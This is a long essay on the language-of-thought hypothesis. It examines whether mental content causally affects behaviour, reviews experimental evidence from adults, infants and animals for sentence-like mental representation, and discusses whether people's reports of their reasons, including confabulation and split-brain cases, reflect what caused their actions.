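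Fodor also has to explain why differences in syntax usually match differences in meaning. Mary and her duplicate have the same symbol with different meanings, while THE NEW NEIGHBOUR and MR JONES are different symbols for the same man. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he gave up narrow content and argued that such mismatches are too rare to matter to psychology, because there is no XYZ on Earth and people usually find out the facts they need to get what they want.

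Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, complain that this underplays the attractions of narrow content, since what we think seems to stay the same whatever our surroundings. A more direct difficulty is that Fodor's answer could explain why the laws are reliable without showing that meaning has any effect, since two things can stay in step without either affecting the other, as two good clocks do.

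### Dretske's wiring

Dretske thought that philosophers had tried to use meaning to explain the wrong thing. He argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that meaning can be what he called a structuring cause, as distinct from a triggering cause. Suppose a terrorist connects a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the next morning the general turns the key and the car explodes. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. The terrorist's work is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key set off a bomb instead of starting the engine.

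His idea applies most easily to simple learning. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on:

1. Because of how the rat's eyes work, a certain brain state occurs when the light is on. In Dretske's sense, the state indicates the light.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while it is in that state, and gets food.
3. The food strengthens the connection between the state and the movement.
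4. After many repetitions, the state reliably causes the rat to press the lever.

If the state had indicated a sound that had nothing to do with the food, pressing the lever when the state occurred would usually have brought no food, and the connection between the state and pressing wouldn't have formed. So what the state indicated helps explain why it now causes the rat to press. This reply avoids Block's comparison with sleeping pills, because indicating a light doesn't mean causing a lever press, and the state indicated the light before it caused any pressing.

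But once the connection exists, the brain state and the connection are enough to produce the next press. An exact copy of the rat, assembled this morning, would also press the lever, even though it had never learned anything. Dretske can answer that he was explaining why the rat has the connection, and that the copy has it for a different reason. That is a fair answer to his own question, but it doesn't show that meaning contributes anything to Mary's walk today, only that it contributed earlier, when the connection formed.

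New thoughts present a further difficulty. Mary reads that a grocery has opened on Mill Lane and goes there. No thought of hers about that shop has ever led to a reward, so learning can't have connected this thought to her movements. Dretske could appeal to the histories of its parts, such as GROCERY and MILL LANE, but he would still need to explain why the new combination leads her to the right place.

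### Computation that responds to meaning

Peacocke, Burge and Rescorla reject the assumption that raises this problem, that mental computation responds only to form. Rescorla calls it an "ungrounded philosophical dogma" in the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models*. In *From Ockham to Turing* he explores the idea that many mental symbols are representational by nature, which leaves no purely formal symbol to cause behaviour instead. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, attributes to Burge the related claim that changing what a system's states represent may change which computation it performs.

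Nobody in this debate thinks that Mary's brain looks up what its symbols mean, but their meaning might affect her behaviour without that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares meaning to a baseball's momentum, which helps determine whether a window breaks even though the window doesn't represent the momentum.

However, making meaning part of what a symbol is doesn't guarantee that meaning affects what the symbol causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* distinguishes the two claims, and reports that Fodor accepted that meaning is part of what a symbol is but denied that computation is sensitive to meaning. Similarly, a banknote has to come from the right bank to be a banknote, but a vending machine would accept a perfect forgery.

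Rescorla tries to establish the stronger claim in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), using an interventionist theory of causes like Woodward's. Mary's case seems to pass an interventionist test, because she walks somewhere else if we change her intention from one about the grocery to one about the post office. But this change also changes the symbol. Woodward would reply that an experimenter who changes a property needn't hold fixed the physical state it consists in. That defence doesn't work for the meaning of GROCERY if Putnam is right, because the meaning can vary while Mary's neurons stay the same. When only the meaning varies, as it does between Mary and her duplicate, their legs move in the same way.

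A defender of Burge might say that walking to this grocery and walking to one on another planet are different actions, and that psychology should explain actions, not just movements. If actions are described that way, the difference in meaning does come with a difference in behaviour. But Mary reached the grocery on Earth partly because she was on Earth. If somebody had secretly moved her to the other planet overnight, she would have walked to the grocery there, even though her intention would still have been about the one at home.

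Egan (2010), in *Computational models*, gives content a more modest role, as a gloss on the computational description. A circuit that adds two numbers does so whether they stand for distances or prices. On her view, saying that they stand for distances helps us understand what the circuit does for an animal finding its way home, but the circuit works the same way without the gloss.

### The symbol for "and"

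The case that meaning has an effect is strongest for logical words. When Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine goes from P&Q to P, the meanings of P and Q make no difference, but the meaning of "&" still might.

If a symbol's role in inference determines its meaning, we can't make "&" mean "or" without changing what the machine infers. We would have to stop the machine from writing P when it finds P&Q, and let it write P&Q when it finds only P. So on this theory Twin Earth creates no difficulty for "&", because its meaning can't vary while the machine's rules stay the same.

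Block's argument still applies to the inference itself. If meaning "and" partly consists in allowing the step from P&Q to P, then saying that the machine took that step because "&" means "and" explains almost nothing. But the meaning could explain effects that aren't part of the definition, such as Mary's trip to the grocery. She sets off because she believes that the grocery is open and that it has juice. If the symbol joining the two claims had meant "or", she might have phoned first. She would still have set off if the symbol had had a different shape but the same role, so its role is a better candidate for the cause than its shape.

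Others might say that "&" means "and" whatever rules the machine follows, because its truth table makes P&Q true only when both parts are true. Then the meaning could stay the same in a faulty machine that wrote nonsense, and it is less clear how the meaning affects any particular step. The meaning might explain why an engineer chose a good rule, or why natural selection favoured one, but that would make it a structuring cause in Dretske's sense.

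Some circuits compute "and" or "or" depending on which voltages count as "true". Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) argue in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* that indeterminacy of this general kind allows content to be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it. The obvious objection is that the same input voltages produce the same output voltage on either reading. Content may help determine which computation such a circuit performs, but a defender of this view still has to show that this affects what the circuit does.

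Even complete success with "and" wouldn't extend to words like GROCERY or SHOP. When Mary uses a belief containing "and" to infer that the shop is open, SHOP is in one of the parts that "and" joins, and everybody agrees that the meaning of those parts is irrelevant to the inference. The meaning of SHOP, unlike that of "and", also seems to depend on the world around her.

### Causing an action by virtue of what a sentence says

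Suppose Mary silently says "grocery" as she leaves the house, and the sound of the word sets off a habit of turning left. The word caused her to turn left, but not because of what it means. If she later says she turned left because she was going to the grocery, she is right about her destination but wrong about how the word made her turn.

An experimenter could test for this. If "the shop where we buy juice" would also have made her turn left, and a meaningless word that sounds like "grocery" wouldn't have, then the effect didn't depend on the sound. The test would show that her brain treats phrases with the same meaning alike. It couldn't show that their meaning, in Putnam's sense, had any effect, because her duplicate on the other planet would pass it too.

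## Experiments on sentence-like structure in human and animal minds

Psychologists can't observe sentences in the mind directly, so they look for indirect signs of them. Someone who thinks in a language should be able to lose part of a thought and keep the rest, and should draw some conclusions because of the form of what they believe. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, collected experiments of this kind on adults, infants and animals. They mostly left out experiments on language and focused on areas where a language of thought seems least likely, such as vision and snap judgements. They accept that people also think with images, maps and associations. They claim that inner sentences explain many of the results better than anything else does, without claiming that this is the only possible explanation.

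Chalmers's distinction between the representational and computational versions of the hypothesis, which he drew in a commentary on their article, helps sort the evidence. All of these experiments measure behaviour, even if only where an infant looks. Some also show that a representation has separable parts, and a few suggest that a process responds to how the parts are arranged.

### Six marks

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties that set a language of thought apart from other kinds of representation:

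1. It has discrete parts, whereas a painting of a red dog has no separate piece for the redness.
2. Its symbols and roles are independent. JOHN is the same symbol in JOHN LOVES MARY and MARY LOVES JOHN, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it. A tree symbol on a map represents the tree's location by its own position, so moving the symbol changes what it represents.
3. It applies predicates to arguments. In JOHN SMOKES, one part picks out John and another attributes smoking to him, and the result is true or false. A picture of John smoking can be more or less accurate, but it doesn't divide in this way.
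4. It has symbols for logical operations, such as NOT, AND, OR and IF. A picture of a park can have no rabbits in it, but no part of the picture means "not".
5. Thinkers use its sentences in inference automatically, without help from a natural language. They can go from A OR B and NOT A to B, whatever A and B are. Somebody can work out a route from a map, but a map on its own contains nothing for that rule to apply to.
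6. Its symbols can be abstract. BOTTLE needn't specify any shape or colour, whereas a picture of a bottle has to give it some shape.

A system could have some of these properties without the others. It might, for instance, join two maps with OR. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the six to occur together, so that finding one makes the others more likely. Their hypothesis predicts that unrelated experiments on the same system will tend to keep finding these properties, which would otherwise be surprising.

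Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery replied, in a commentary published with the article, that it never reports more than four of the six properties in any one system, and that neural networks can have several of them too. They also objected that the article doesn't explain what makes something the same symbol in a different role. It needs to explain this because Quilty-Dunn and colleagues deny that Smolensky's tensor products have the second property, on the grounds that the original symbols don't survive in the matrix. Gary Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, asks whether people's thoughts might also only approximate this sort of structure.

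Lupyan also objects that the standard examples of discrete parts come from English, not from thought. Even in English the parts may be less obvious than they seem to educated adults, since only children who can read are able to count the words in a spoken sentence. This is weak evidence against Mentalese, because a child might use words well without being able to count them, and nobody expects people to be able to inspect their Mentalese.

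### Files for objects

If several identical dots move around a screen, people can keep track of a few of them. Psychologists explain this by supposing that the visual system opens an "object file" for each tracked dot, a temporary record that follows the dot and stores information about it. People can keep tracking an object while its colour or shape changes, and even after they have forgotten these features. So the representation of the object seems to be separate from the representations of its features.

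The features also seem to be separate from each other. In a 2013 experiment by Timothy Brady and his colleagues, people could forget whether a book had been open or closed and still remember its colour, or the other way round. In other experiments, people remembered a feature correctly but attributed it to the wrong object. The results are similar when people repeat a word aloud throughout the experiment, so they probably aren't relying on a silent description such as "open red book". These studies are good evidence of structure in a representation, but they don't involve any inference.

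Attah and Machery thought that swapping the colours of two objects was too easy a test of whether symbols are independent of their roles. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agreed that a mistake made while first combining colours with shapes would show very little, but their evidence concerns features that people had already stored together. If these features had faded together, as psychologists once thought they did, the evidence would have counted against inner sentences.

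Object files also seem to contain abstract symbols. In an experiment from 2000, a picture of an apple appeared briefly on one of two shapes, and the shapes then moved. When the word "apple" appeared, people responded faster if it was on the shape that had carried the picture. In a related experiment, "bread" gave no such advantage to "butter", so association doesn't seem to explain the effect. Adults might have silently named the apple, but infants show something similar. In a 2019 study by Melissa Kibbe and Alan Leslie, six-month-olds saw two objects hidden one after the other. They didn't notice when the first object's surface features changed, but they did notice when it changed from a face to a ball.

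Block thinks this evidence concerns visual working memory, which holds what people have just seen, rather than perception, which he thinks is more like a picture. If two nearby lights flash alternately at the right rate, people see a single object moving between them, and if one light is larger, the object seems to grow smoothly on the way. The further apart the lights are, the longer the interval between flashes has to be. One would expect an image-like representation to change gradually like this, but not a sentence-like one.

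Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that the files people use in memory also produce this kind of apparent motion, but that they could settle for a claim about memory. Limiting the claim in this way would do little to weaken it as an explanation of action. Mary goes to the refrigerator because she remembers seeing juice there, not because she can currently see it.

A study of relations between objects comes closer to the structure of a sentence. In 2021, Alon Hafri and his colleagues asked people to search a series of pictures for a target such as a phone in a cup. People were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. They had evidently registered that one thing contained another, separately from what the things were. Lupyan describes a less clear-cut result from his work with Lilia Rissman. When people had to sort pictures by who was acting on whom, about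 40% never worked out the rule. Those who did were better at applying it to some agents than to others, depending on how much the agent resembled a typical one or the examples from training. This shouldn't happen if anything could fill the role of AGENT equally well, but it might if the role is abstract and recognising who fills it is a matter of degree.

### One object or two

In 1996 Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants a duck that came out from behind a screen and went back, followed by a ball that did the same. When the screen came down, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was only one object, which suggests they had expected two. Ten-month-olds didn't look longer, and seemed unable to use the difference between a duck and a ball to work out how many objects there were.

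In 2018, Maayan Stavans and Renée Baillargeon got four-month-olds to succeed at a similar task by first showing them what the objects did, such as a marker drawing or a knife cutting. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that young infants already have abstract categories and can reason with them, but need a hint about which information matters.

In her commentary, Xu disagreed. She argued that to show that infants have a concept such as DUCK, an experimenter has to find that they can use the difference between a duck and a ball to count objects but can't use the difference between two ducks, even though they can see that the ducks differ. She pointed out that the work by Baillargeon and others wasn't designed to test this. Infants also hear many words for things in their first year, and Xu thinks that learning these words may be what gives their thoughts the form of a language.

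Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accepted that the evidence about categories such as DUCK before 12 months isn't decisive. They also cited a 2021 experiment in which Barbara Pomiechowska and Teodora Gliga showed 12-month-olds several examples of feathers, guitars and other things for which the infants had no words. After the infants had seen the examples sorted into kinds, their recorded brain activity showed a response when an object changed into one of another kind, but not when it changed into another of the same kind. So infants can acquire a category without a label for it. But these infants were a year old and had learned other words, so Xu could still say that word learning had changed how they represented objects in general. The experiments on counting show infants behaving as if they had abstract symbols, but give little evidence about how the symbols are arranged.

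### Which cup

Researchers usually look for OR and NOT in creatures that can't talk by using a test that Josep Call published in 2004. The experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows the animal that one cup is empty and lets it choose. If the animal thinks that the treat is in cup A or cup B, and then that it isn't in A, it can infer that the treat is in B. Adult great apes tend to choose correctly, as do some two-year-old children. In many other species some animals pass, but Carey notes that often half or more fail even after hundreds of training trials.

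An animal can pass the test without using OR. In 2016 Shilpa Mody and Carey suggested that the animal might have two unconnected thoughts, MAYBE IN A and MAYBE IN B, and drop the thought about A when it sees that A is empty. It would then choose B without concluding that the treat must be there.

Mody and Carey used four cups in two pairs and hid a sticker in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the untouched pair has a 50% chance of containing one. A child who thought "maybe" about each cup separately, without connecting the cups in a pair, would have three options left and no reason to choose among them, so she would pick the certain cup about a third of the time. Two-and-a-half-year-olds failed this test, three-year-olds passed, and five-year-olds did better still. In 2019, an African grey parrot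 called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version, doing better than the five-year-olds. Olive baboons had more moderate success in 2021.

Griffin behaved as he would if he had made the inference, and unconnected MAYBEs can't explain how he did it. But Carey has proposed another way to explain some of these results without logic. Suppose one treat is in a lone cup and another is in one of a pair of cups. A child might imagine only one possible arrangement, with treats in the lone cup and, say, the left cup of the pair, and assume it is the actual one. She would then have no reason to prefer the lone cup and would choose it half the time, which is roughly what children as old as three do.

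This proposal explains the children's results and perhaps the baboons', but not those of Griffin, who was right far more than half the time. It also doesn't easily fit a 2021 study in which Jan Engelmann and his colleagues put food in one of two boxes, each with its own rope. If a chimpanzee pulled only one rope, the other box fell out of reach. The chimpanzees usually pulled both ropes when they couldn't see into the boxes and only one when they could, so they seem to have kept both possibilities in mind. However, when an experimenter drops a treat into a transparent tube shaped like an upside-down Y, chimpanzees, monkeys and children under four put a hand under only one opening. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that watching something fall encourages them to imagine a single path. That is plausible, but the tube results still count against the idea that these animals generally reason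 with OR.

NOT may appear later than OR. In 2022 Roman Feiman, Mody and Carey reported that 15-month-olds fail even the two-cup test, and half the time choose the cup they have just seen is empty. Control experiments showed that the infants wanted the toy, remembered it, and weren't confused by how the experimenter had shown them the empty cup. Children succeeded by 17 months. Carey points out that children learning French or Hungarian understand words for "no" and "not" by 17 or 18 months, so language might give them the concept of negation.

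Quilty-Dunn and colleagues ask why three-year-olds still choose at random between a certain treat and a possible one if learning the word "not" makes children logical. The question is reasonable but isn't a strong objection, because a child could have the concept NOT and still lack a way to represent that something is merely possible.

### The snake and the ball

Infants who are too young to choose the right cup may still be able to work out what should be in it. In 2018 Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and his colleagues tested 12- and 19-month-olds on scenes such as this one:

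1. The infant sees a snake and a ball, and both go out of sight.
2. One of them ends up in a cup, but the infant can't tell which.
3. The snake comes out from its hiding place, so the ball must be in the cup.
4. The cup's contents come into view.

The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to contain a second snake, which suggests that they had expected the ball. The experimenters also recorded infants' and adults' eyes. When the snake came out, the pupils of both adults and 12-month-olds widened, and their eyes moved quickly to the object that was still hidden.

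Carey explains this without OR or NOT. The infant has an object file for the snake and another for the ball, and has to match each to one of two things in the scene. When the infant sees the snake, she matches it to the snake file. The ball file and the thing in the cup are left over, so she matches them to each other.

On this explanation, the adults were probably matching files too, since their eyes behaved in the same way. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that both infants and adults were using logic. Adults can certainly do so, but they may well use an easier method when one is available. Luca Bonatti, one of the experimenters, wrote with two colleagues in 2023 that it still wasn't clear whether the infants had thought "A or B", "maybe A, maybe B" or something like "unknown x". The experiment therefore shows that infants form the right expectation and do some mental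 work when the evidence arrives, but not that this work depends on the form of a sentence.

Porot and Mandelbaum still described the age at which negation appears as an open question in 2025, with some estimates at 12 months or younger and others at 17 to 19 months. The estimates come from different tasks, and looking at a surprising result demands less of an infant than choosing a cup. A 12-month-old might therefore make the inference but be unable to act on it. If so, the looking experiment would be evidence for inner sentences, but not for the claim that they cause action at that age.

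### Logic without trying

Adults can reason with "or" and "not", but they may do so only deliberately and in English. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues therefore looked for logic in judgements that people make quickly or without meaning to. In one task, people read an argument such as "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" and decide whether the conclusion is true. They don't need to consider whether it follows, yet they are slower to reject "penguins fly" after a valid argument than after an invalid one. The effect persists when they have to remember something else at the same time. In 2021 Stephanie Howarth and her colleagues found that people were sensitive to validity even when told to answer at random.

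In these experiments, the form of an argument affects how people process it, as the computational claim requires. An additional memory task should also leave participants little capacity for inner speech. But they had just read the arguments in English, and understanding an English sentence already involves working out its structure. The experiments therefore show that people respond to form automatically, but not whether that form belongs to a Mentalese sentence or an English one.

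In 2012 Carlo Reverberi and his colleagues showed people a premise without their being aware of seeing it. The premise still triggered an inference of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". This is the most direct evidence that people can draw a logical conclusion unconsciously. It doesn't show that they can unconsciously make the inference the infants are supposed to make, from "A or B" and "not A" to "B".

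In 2021, Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham studied how inference affects attitudes. Participants read a sentence saying that a green circle would mean someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and a purple pentagon would mean he was malicious. They then saw a shape and took an implicit association test, which measures how easily people pair a person or group with good or bad words when sorting items quickly.

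People who saw the pentagon came to have a negative attitude to Ibbonif and his group, the Niffites. If they had merely associated him with the words they had read, one good and one bad, the two should have cancelled out. People who saw no shape after the sentence formed no attitude. In another version, the shape didn't satisfy the condition, so it implied nothing about Ibbonif. Only people who had accepted a fallacious inference on a separate question changed their attitudes in that version.

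The result counts against the idea that attitudes of this kind come only from repeated pairings. It also shows that the arrangement of words affected behaviour, since the sentence contained both shapes and both adjectives whichever shape appeared. But participants had time to think consciously, "so Ibbonif is malicious". They might have reasoned in English and then formed an ordinary association between Ibbonif and the conclusion.

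### Learning what "wudsy" means

The experiments on object files and cups involve very simple thoughts. To find out which logical symbols adults have, researchers have compared how people and various programs learn complicated concepts. The programs use a probabilistic language of thought, which combines inner sentences with the mathematics of uncertain evidence.

Suppose a learner is considering two rules for what counts as a wudsy, BLUE and BLUE OR GREEN. She starts with a preference for short rules. If each additional symbol makes a rule a quarter as likely, BLUE OR GREEN, which has two more symbols, is a sixteenth as likely as BLUE. She also allows for mistakes, and assumes that whoever labels the objects gets 90% of them right. After each example she multiplies:

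probability of a rule given the examples ∝ prior probability of the rule × probability of the examples if the rule is true

A blue wudsy is equally likely under both rules, so it doesn't change the odds between them. The label on a green wudsy has a probability of 0.9 if the rule is BLUE OR GREEN and 0.1 if the rule is BLUE, so each green wudsy multiplies the odds in favour of BLUE OR GREEN by nine.

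| Examples so far | Odds, BLUE to BLUE OR GREEN | Probability of BLUE OR GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| A blue wudsy | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| And a green wudsy | 16 to 9 | 36% |
| And another green wudsy | 16 to 81 | 84% |

The learner at first treats a green wudsy as a probable mistake, and changes her mind when she sees another.

How quickly she does so depends on which symbols she has. Suppose she has no symbol for "or", only NAND, which means "not both". She can still express "blue or green" as (BLUE NAND BLUE) NAND (GREEN NAND GREEN), but that takes seven symbols instead of three. BLUE therefore starts with odds of 4,096 to 1, and it takes four green wudsies to overturn it. Which rules people find easy and when they change their minds can therefore be evidence of which logical symbols they have.

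In 2016, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman compared how well different programs predicted people's answers, in the experiment that Loo and colleagues later adapted for language models. Programs that stored only features, or only the similarity of new objects to old ones, predicted poorly. Programs that built everything from a single connective such as NAND did better. Those with separate symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if" did better again, and the best also had symbols for "all" and "some". Adding symbols that let a program express still more did not improve its predictions further.

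This is indirect evidence of computation over structured rules, because it depends on which programs the experimenters compared. Loo and colleagues' adjusted language model later predicted people's answers better than the symbolic program did.

Lupyan accepts that adults do well with coloured shapes, but thinks such tasks are unusually easy to put into words. People do worse even with very simple rules when the features are hard to name. They find "one or the other but not both" notoriously difficult, and children under about five struggle to learn categories from the simplest logical rules. He also notes that the 2016 experiment tested adults, and that Piantadosi has since argued that people could learn symbols such as AND and OR instead of starting with them. If people learn these symbols partly from English, the experiments are not evidence of a logic that comes before language.

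A 2021 study by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and his colleagues partly answers the point about names. They asked people to find the odd one out in a group of shapes. The participants included French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults with no formal education and no words for geometric shapes. A model that stored each shape as a list of geometric properties matched people's performance better than the neural networks the researchers tried. The result supports structured representations of shape in people who can't name the shapes, but it has no bearing on whether they have OR.

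### A useful model or a true one

Even a program that predicted every answer people gave might not describe how they reached it. Some critics say the language of thought is only a source of models, which can be helpful even though the processes in people's heads don't fully meet its requirements. Similarly, an economist can predict what shoppers will buy by treating them as if they solved equations.

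Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that a good fit isn't proof, but they think that a model which captures behaviour better than its rivals gives some reason to believe that something like it happens in the mind. They rely on the other experiments for the rest of their case. The critics' view is most convincing for the wudsy experiment, where a quite different system fits the answers better. It is less convincing for memory, where people forget an object's colour but remember its shape. This suggests that colour and shape are separate in the representation itself, not just in a convenient description of it.

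Someone could have definite inner sentences and still make graded, fallible judgements, so people's frequent mistakes in reasoning are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues argue in *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought* that the effects of inner sentences should rarely be easy to see, because a thinker also has to recognise things and draw on what she knows about the world. For example, most people infer from the sentence "Alice beat Bart at tug-of-war" that Alice is stronger and that both are human. Both conclusions are probable, but neither follows logically from the sentence.

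That may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since its defenders could blame any failure on some other part of the mind. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues recognise this danger and say that anyone who appeals to such limits should specify them and suggest an experiment that removes them. Stephanie Alderete and Xu did something like this in 2023. They gave three-year-olds a choice between two transparent gumball machines, one that might produce the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to. The children had no hidden locations to remember, and they chose the right machine about 90% of the time. A similar simplification might help the 15-month-olds who choose the empty cup. If nothing helps them, Carey's view that they don't yet have NOT will look more likely.

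## Whether people's reports of their reasons affect what they do

A three-year-old who goes to the right gumball machine can't say much about why, but an adult nearly always can. If Mary says "I went because I wanted some juice" after going to the refrigerator, most people would believe her. If the language-of-thought hypothesis is true, a sentence in her desire box helped cause her to go. It doesn't follow that her English sentence described the one in her desire box, or that saying it affected what she did.

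The refrigerator machine works without a loudspeaker. An engineer could add one that played "I wanted juice" whenever the door opened, even when the desire box held a desire for milk. The engineer could instead connect the loudspeaker to the desire box, or add a microphone so that the machine stored its announcements as beliefs. The hypothesis is compatible with all these designs, so only evidence about people can show which one Mary resembles.

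### Four ways to connect a report with an action

There are at least four possibilities:

1. Mary's desire for juice causes her report, but something else, such as habit, caused the walk.
2. The desire causes both the walk and the report.
3. The report causes something she does later. Having said that she wanted juice, she adds it to the shopping list.
4. She infers the report from what she did. She finds herself at an open refrigerator, and wanting juice is the obvious explanation.

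Suppose an experimenter could change Mary's desire directly, or change what she says while leaving the desire alone. The four patterns predict different results.

| Pattern | If the desire is changed | If only the report is changed |
|---|---|---|
| Desire causes the report but not the walk | The report changes and the walk doesn't | Nothing else changes |
| Desire causes both | Both change | Nothing else changes |
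| Report causes later action | Later action changes if the report does | Later action changes |
| Report is inferred from the walk | The report changes only if the walk does | The walk stays the same |

These patterns can combine. Mary might infer from her walk to the refrigerator that she wanted juice, say so, and then buy some because she said it. Her report would have led her to buy juice even if she had gone to the refrigerator out of boredom.

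Whether reports are accurate is therefore a separate question from whether they affect behaviour. An experimenter can test accuracy by changing the cause of an action and seeing whether people's reports change with it. Testing for effects requires changing the report and watching what people do next.

### Copying a belief or interpreting oneself

Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a simple way for a person to know what she believes. Suppose Mary's belief box contains JUICE IS IN THE FRIDGE. A monitoring mechanism copies this representation, puts the copy into the blank in I BELIEVE THAT ___, and adds the result to the belief box. Mary can then express this new belief in English, as she would any other. The mechanism can do the same for a desire, using I DESIRE THAT ___.

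The mechanism can work without any understanding of psychology, and Nichols and Stich say it would be trivial to implement. That is true if each belief is a separate item that the mechanism can copy. It would be much harder if Mary's beliefs were stored like those in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network, where the same weights held all of them. Nichols and Stich's theory fits the language-of-thought hypothesis well but doesn't depend on it, because the theory doesn't require the items to be sentence-like.

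They distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. The monitoring mechanism only detects mental states. To explain or predict her own actions, Mary uses the same general knowledge of psychology that she uses for other people. Her report "I want some juice" is a claim about what is in her desire box, while "I went because I wanted some juice" is also a claim about causes. A mechanism that copies the contents of the boxes doesn't record which of them led to which action. Alice wanted both to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant, and the mechanism would correctly report both desires without identifying which one made her go to the office.

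Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, denies that people have any such mechanism for their beliefs and desires. He thinks they learn about their own attitudes by using the same abilities they use to understand others. Mary has more evidence about herself than her housemate has, because she is aware of her inner speech, mental images and feelings as well as her behaviour, but she has to interpret all of it. If she silently says "juice, fridge", she works out what she wants much as her housemate would if Mary had said it aloud. A review of Carruthers's later book, *The Opacity of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls him Ryle's heir, because Ryle also held that people find out about themselves in the same ways as they find out about others.

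Nichols and Stich ridicule the idea that people learn what they think by watching themselves, using an old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine. How am I?" A person sitting still can say what she is thinking about, or how she has just solved a problem in her head, although she has done almost nothing she could have observed. This is a good objection to a theory that allows only outward behaviour as evidence, but a weaker one to Carruthers's theory, since a person sitting still may be silently talking to herself all the time. However, his theory seems to predict that people who report little inner speech will be worse at knowing what they think, unless images or feelings make up for it.

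Evidence from children doesn't settle the matter either. A three-year-old who opens a sweet box and finds pencils typically says that somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect pencils, and she tends to say that she expected pencils herself. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff took such parallels to show that children apply the same theory to themselves and others. Nichols and Stich argue that the parallels are mostly illusory. In this case they could also say that the monitoring mechanism copies only what is in the belief box now, so it couldn't recover a belief the child has given up.

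Carruthers's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), relies mainly on confabulation, in which people sincerely report thoughts they almost certainly never had. These mistakes resemble the ones people make about others. His opponents have to say that people sometimes detect their thoughts and sometimes interpret themselves, which is reasonable if they can predict which will happen. Nichols and Stich do predict that mistakes will mostly concern causes, but they don't say which process prevails when the two disagree. In *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, Rimkevičius (2020) examines Carruthers's claims that his theory explains nearly all older findings and makes new predictions.

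### Stockings, detergents and swinging cords

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) changed the causes of what people did and then asked them for their reasons. In a shop, 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

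In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. Studying the related pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students gave reasons such as that their mothers used it. Some of these reasons may have been correct, because on those averages about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third said that the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some answers, far more students claimed an influence than could have experienced one.

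Nisbett and Wilson also describe a problem that Norman Maier set in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anybody to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the useful one hadn't.

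Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible. They supported this by asking other people to read descriptions of some of the experiments and guess what would influence the participants. The guesses were close to the participants' own reports, including the mistaken ones. If someone who has only read about a choice explains it the same way as the person who made it, there is little reason to think that the second person's explanation came from introspection.

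Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better at predicting the effects than participants were at reporting them. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Even where position made a difference, something else may have been a more important cause. Critics later argued that several studies by Nisbett and his colleagues used the wrong statistical tests, and that one of them, on judgements of a job applicant, showed that people had some access to their reasons.

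The stocking experiment is also consistent with accurate reports. Suppose a shopper looked at the pairs from left to right and picked the last one because it felt softer to her. "It felt softer" would be a true account of how she chose, although she didn't know that its position had made it feel softer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that people introspect on the process of deciding, and that researchers have wrongly expected them to introspect on the causes of that process. In terms of the language-of-thought hypothesis, a person could correctly report the sentence that led to her choice without knowing what caused that sentence.

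This defence works less well for Maier's cord experiment. People who said that the twirling weight had given them the idea were describing a step in their own thinking, and they were probably wrong about it.

### When the cause is out of reach

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives visual information from the right of where the person is looking. The right half controls the left hand and receives visual information from the left.

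In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" so that only the right half of a patient's brain received it. The patient got up, and when Gazzaniga asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke.

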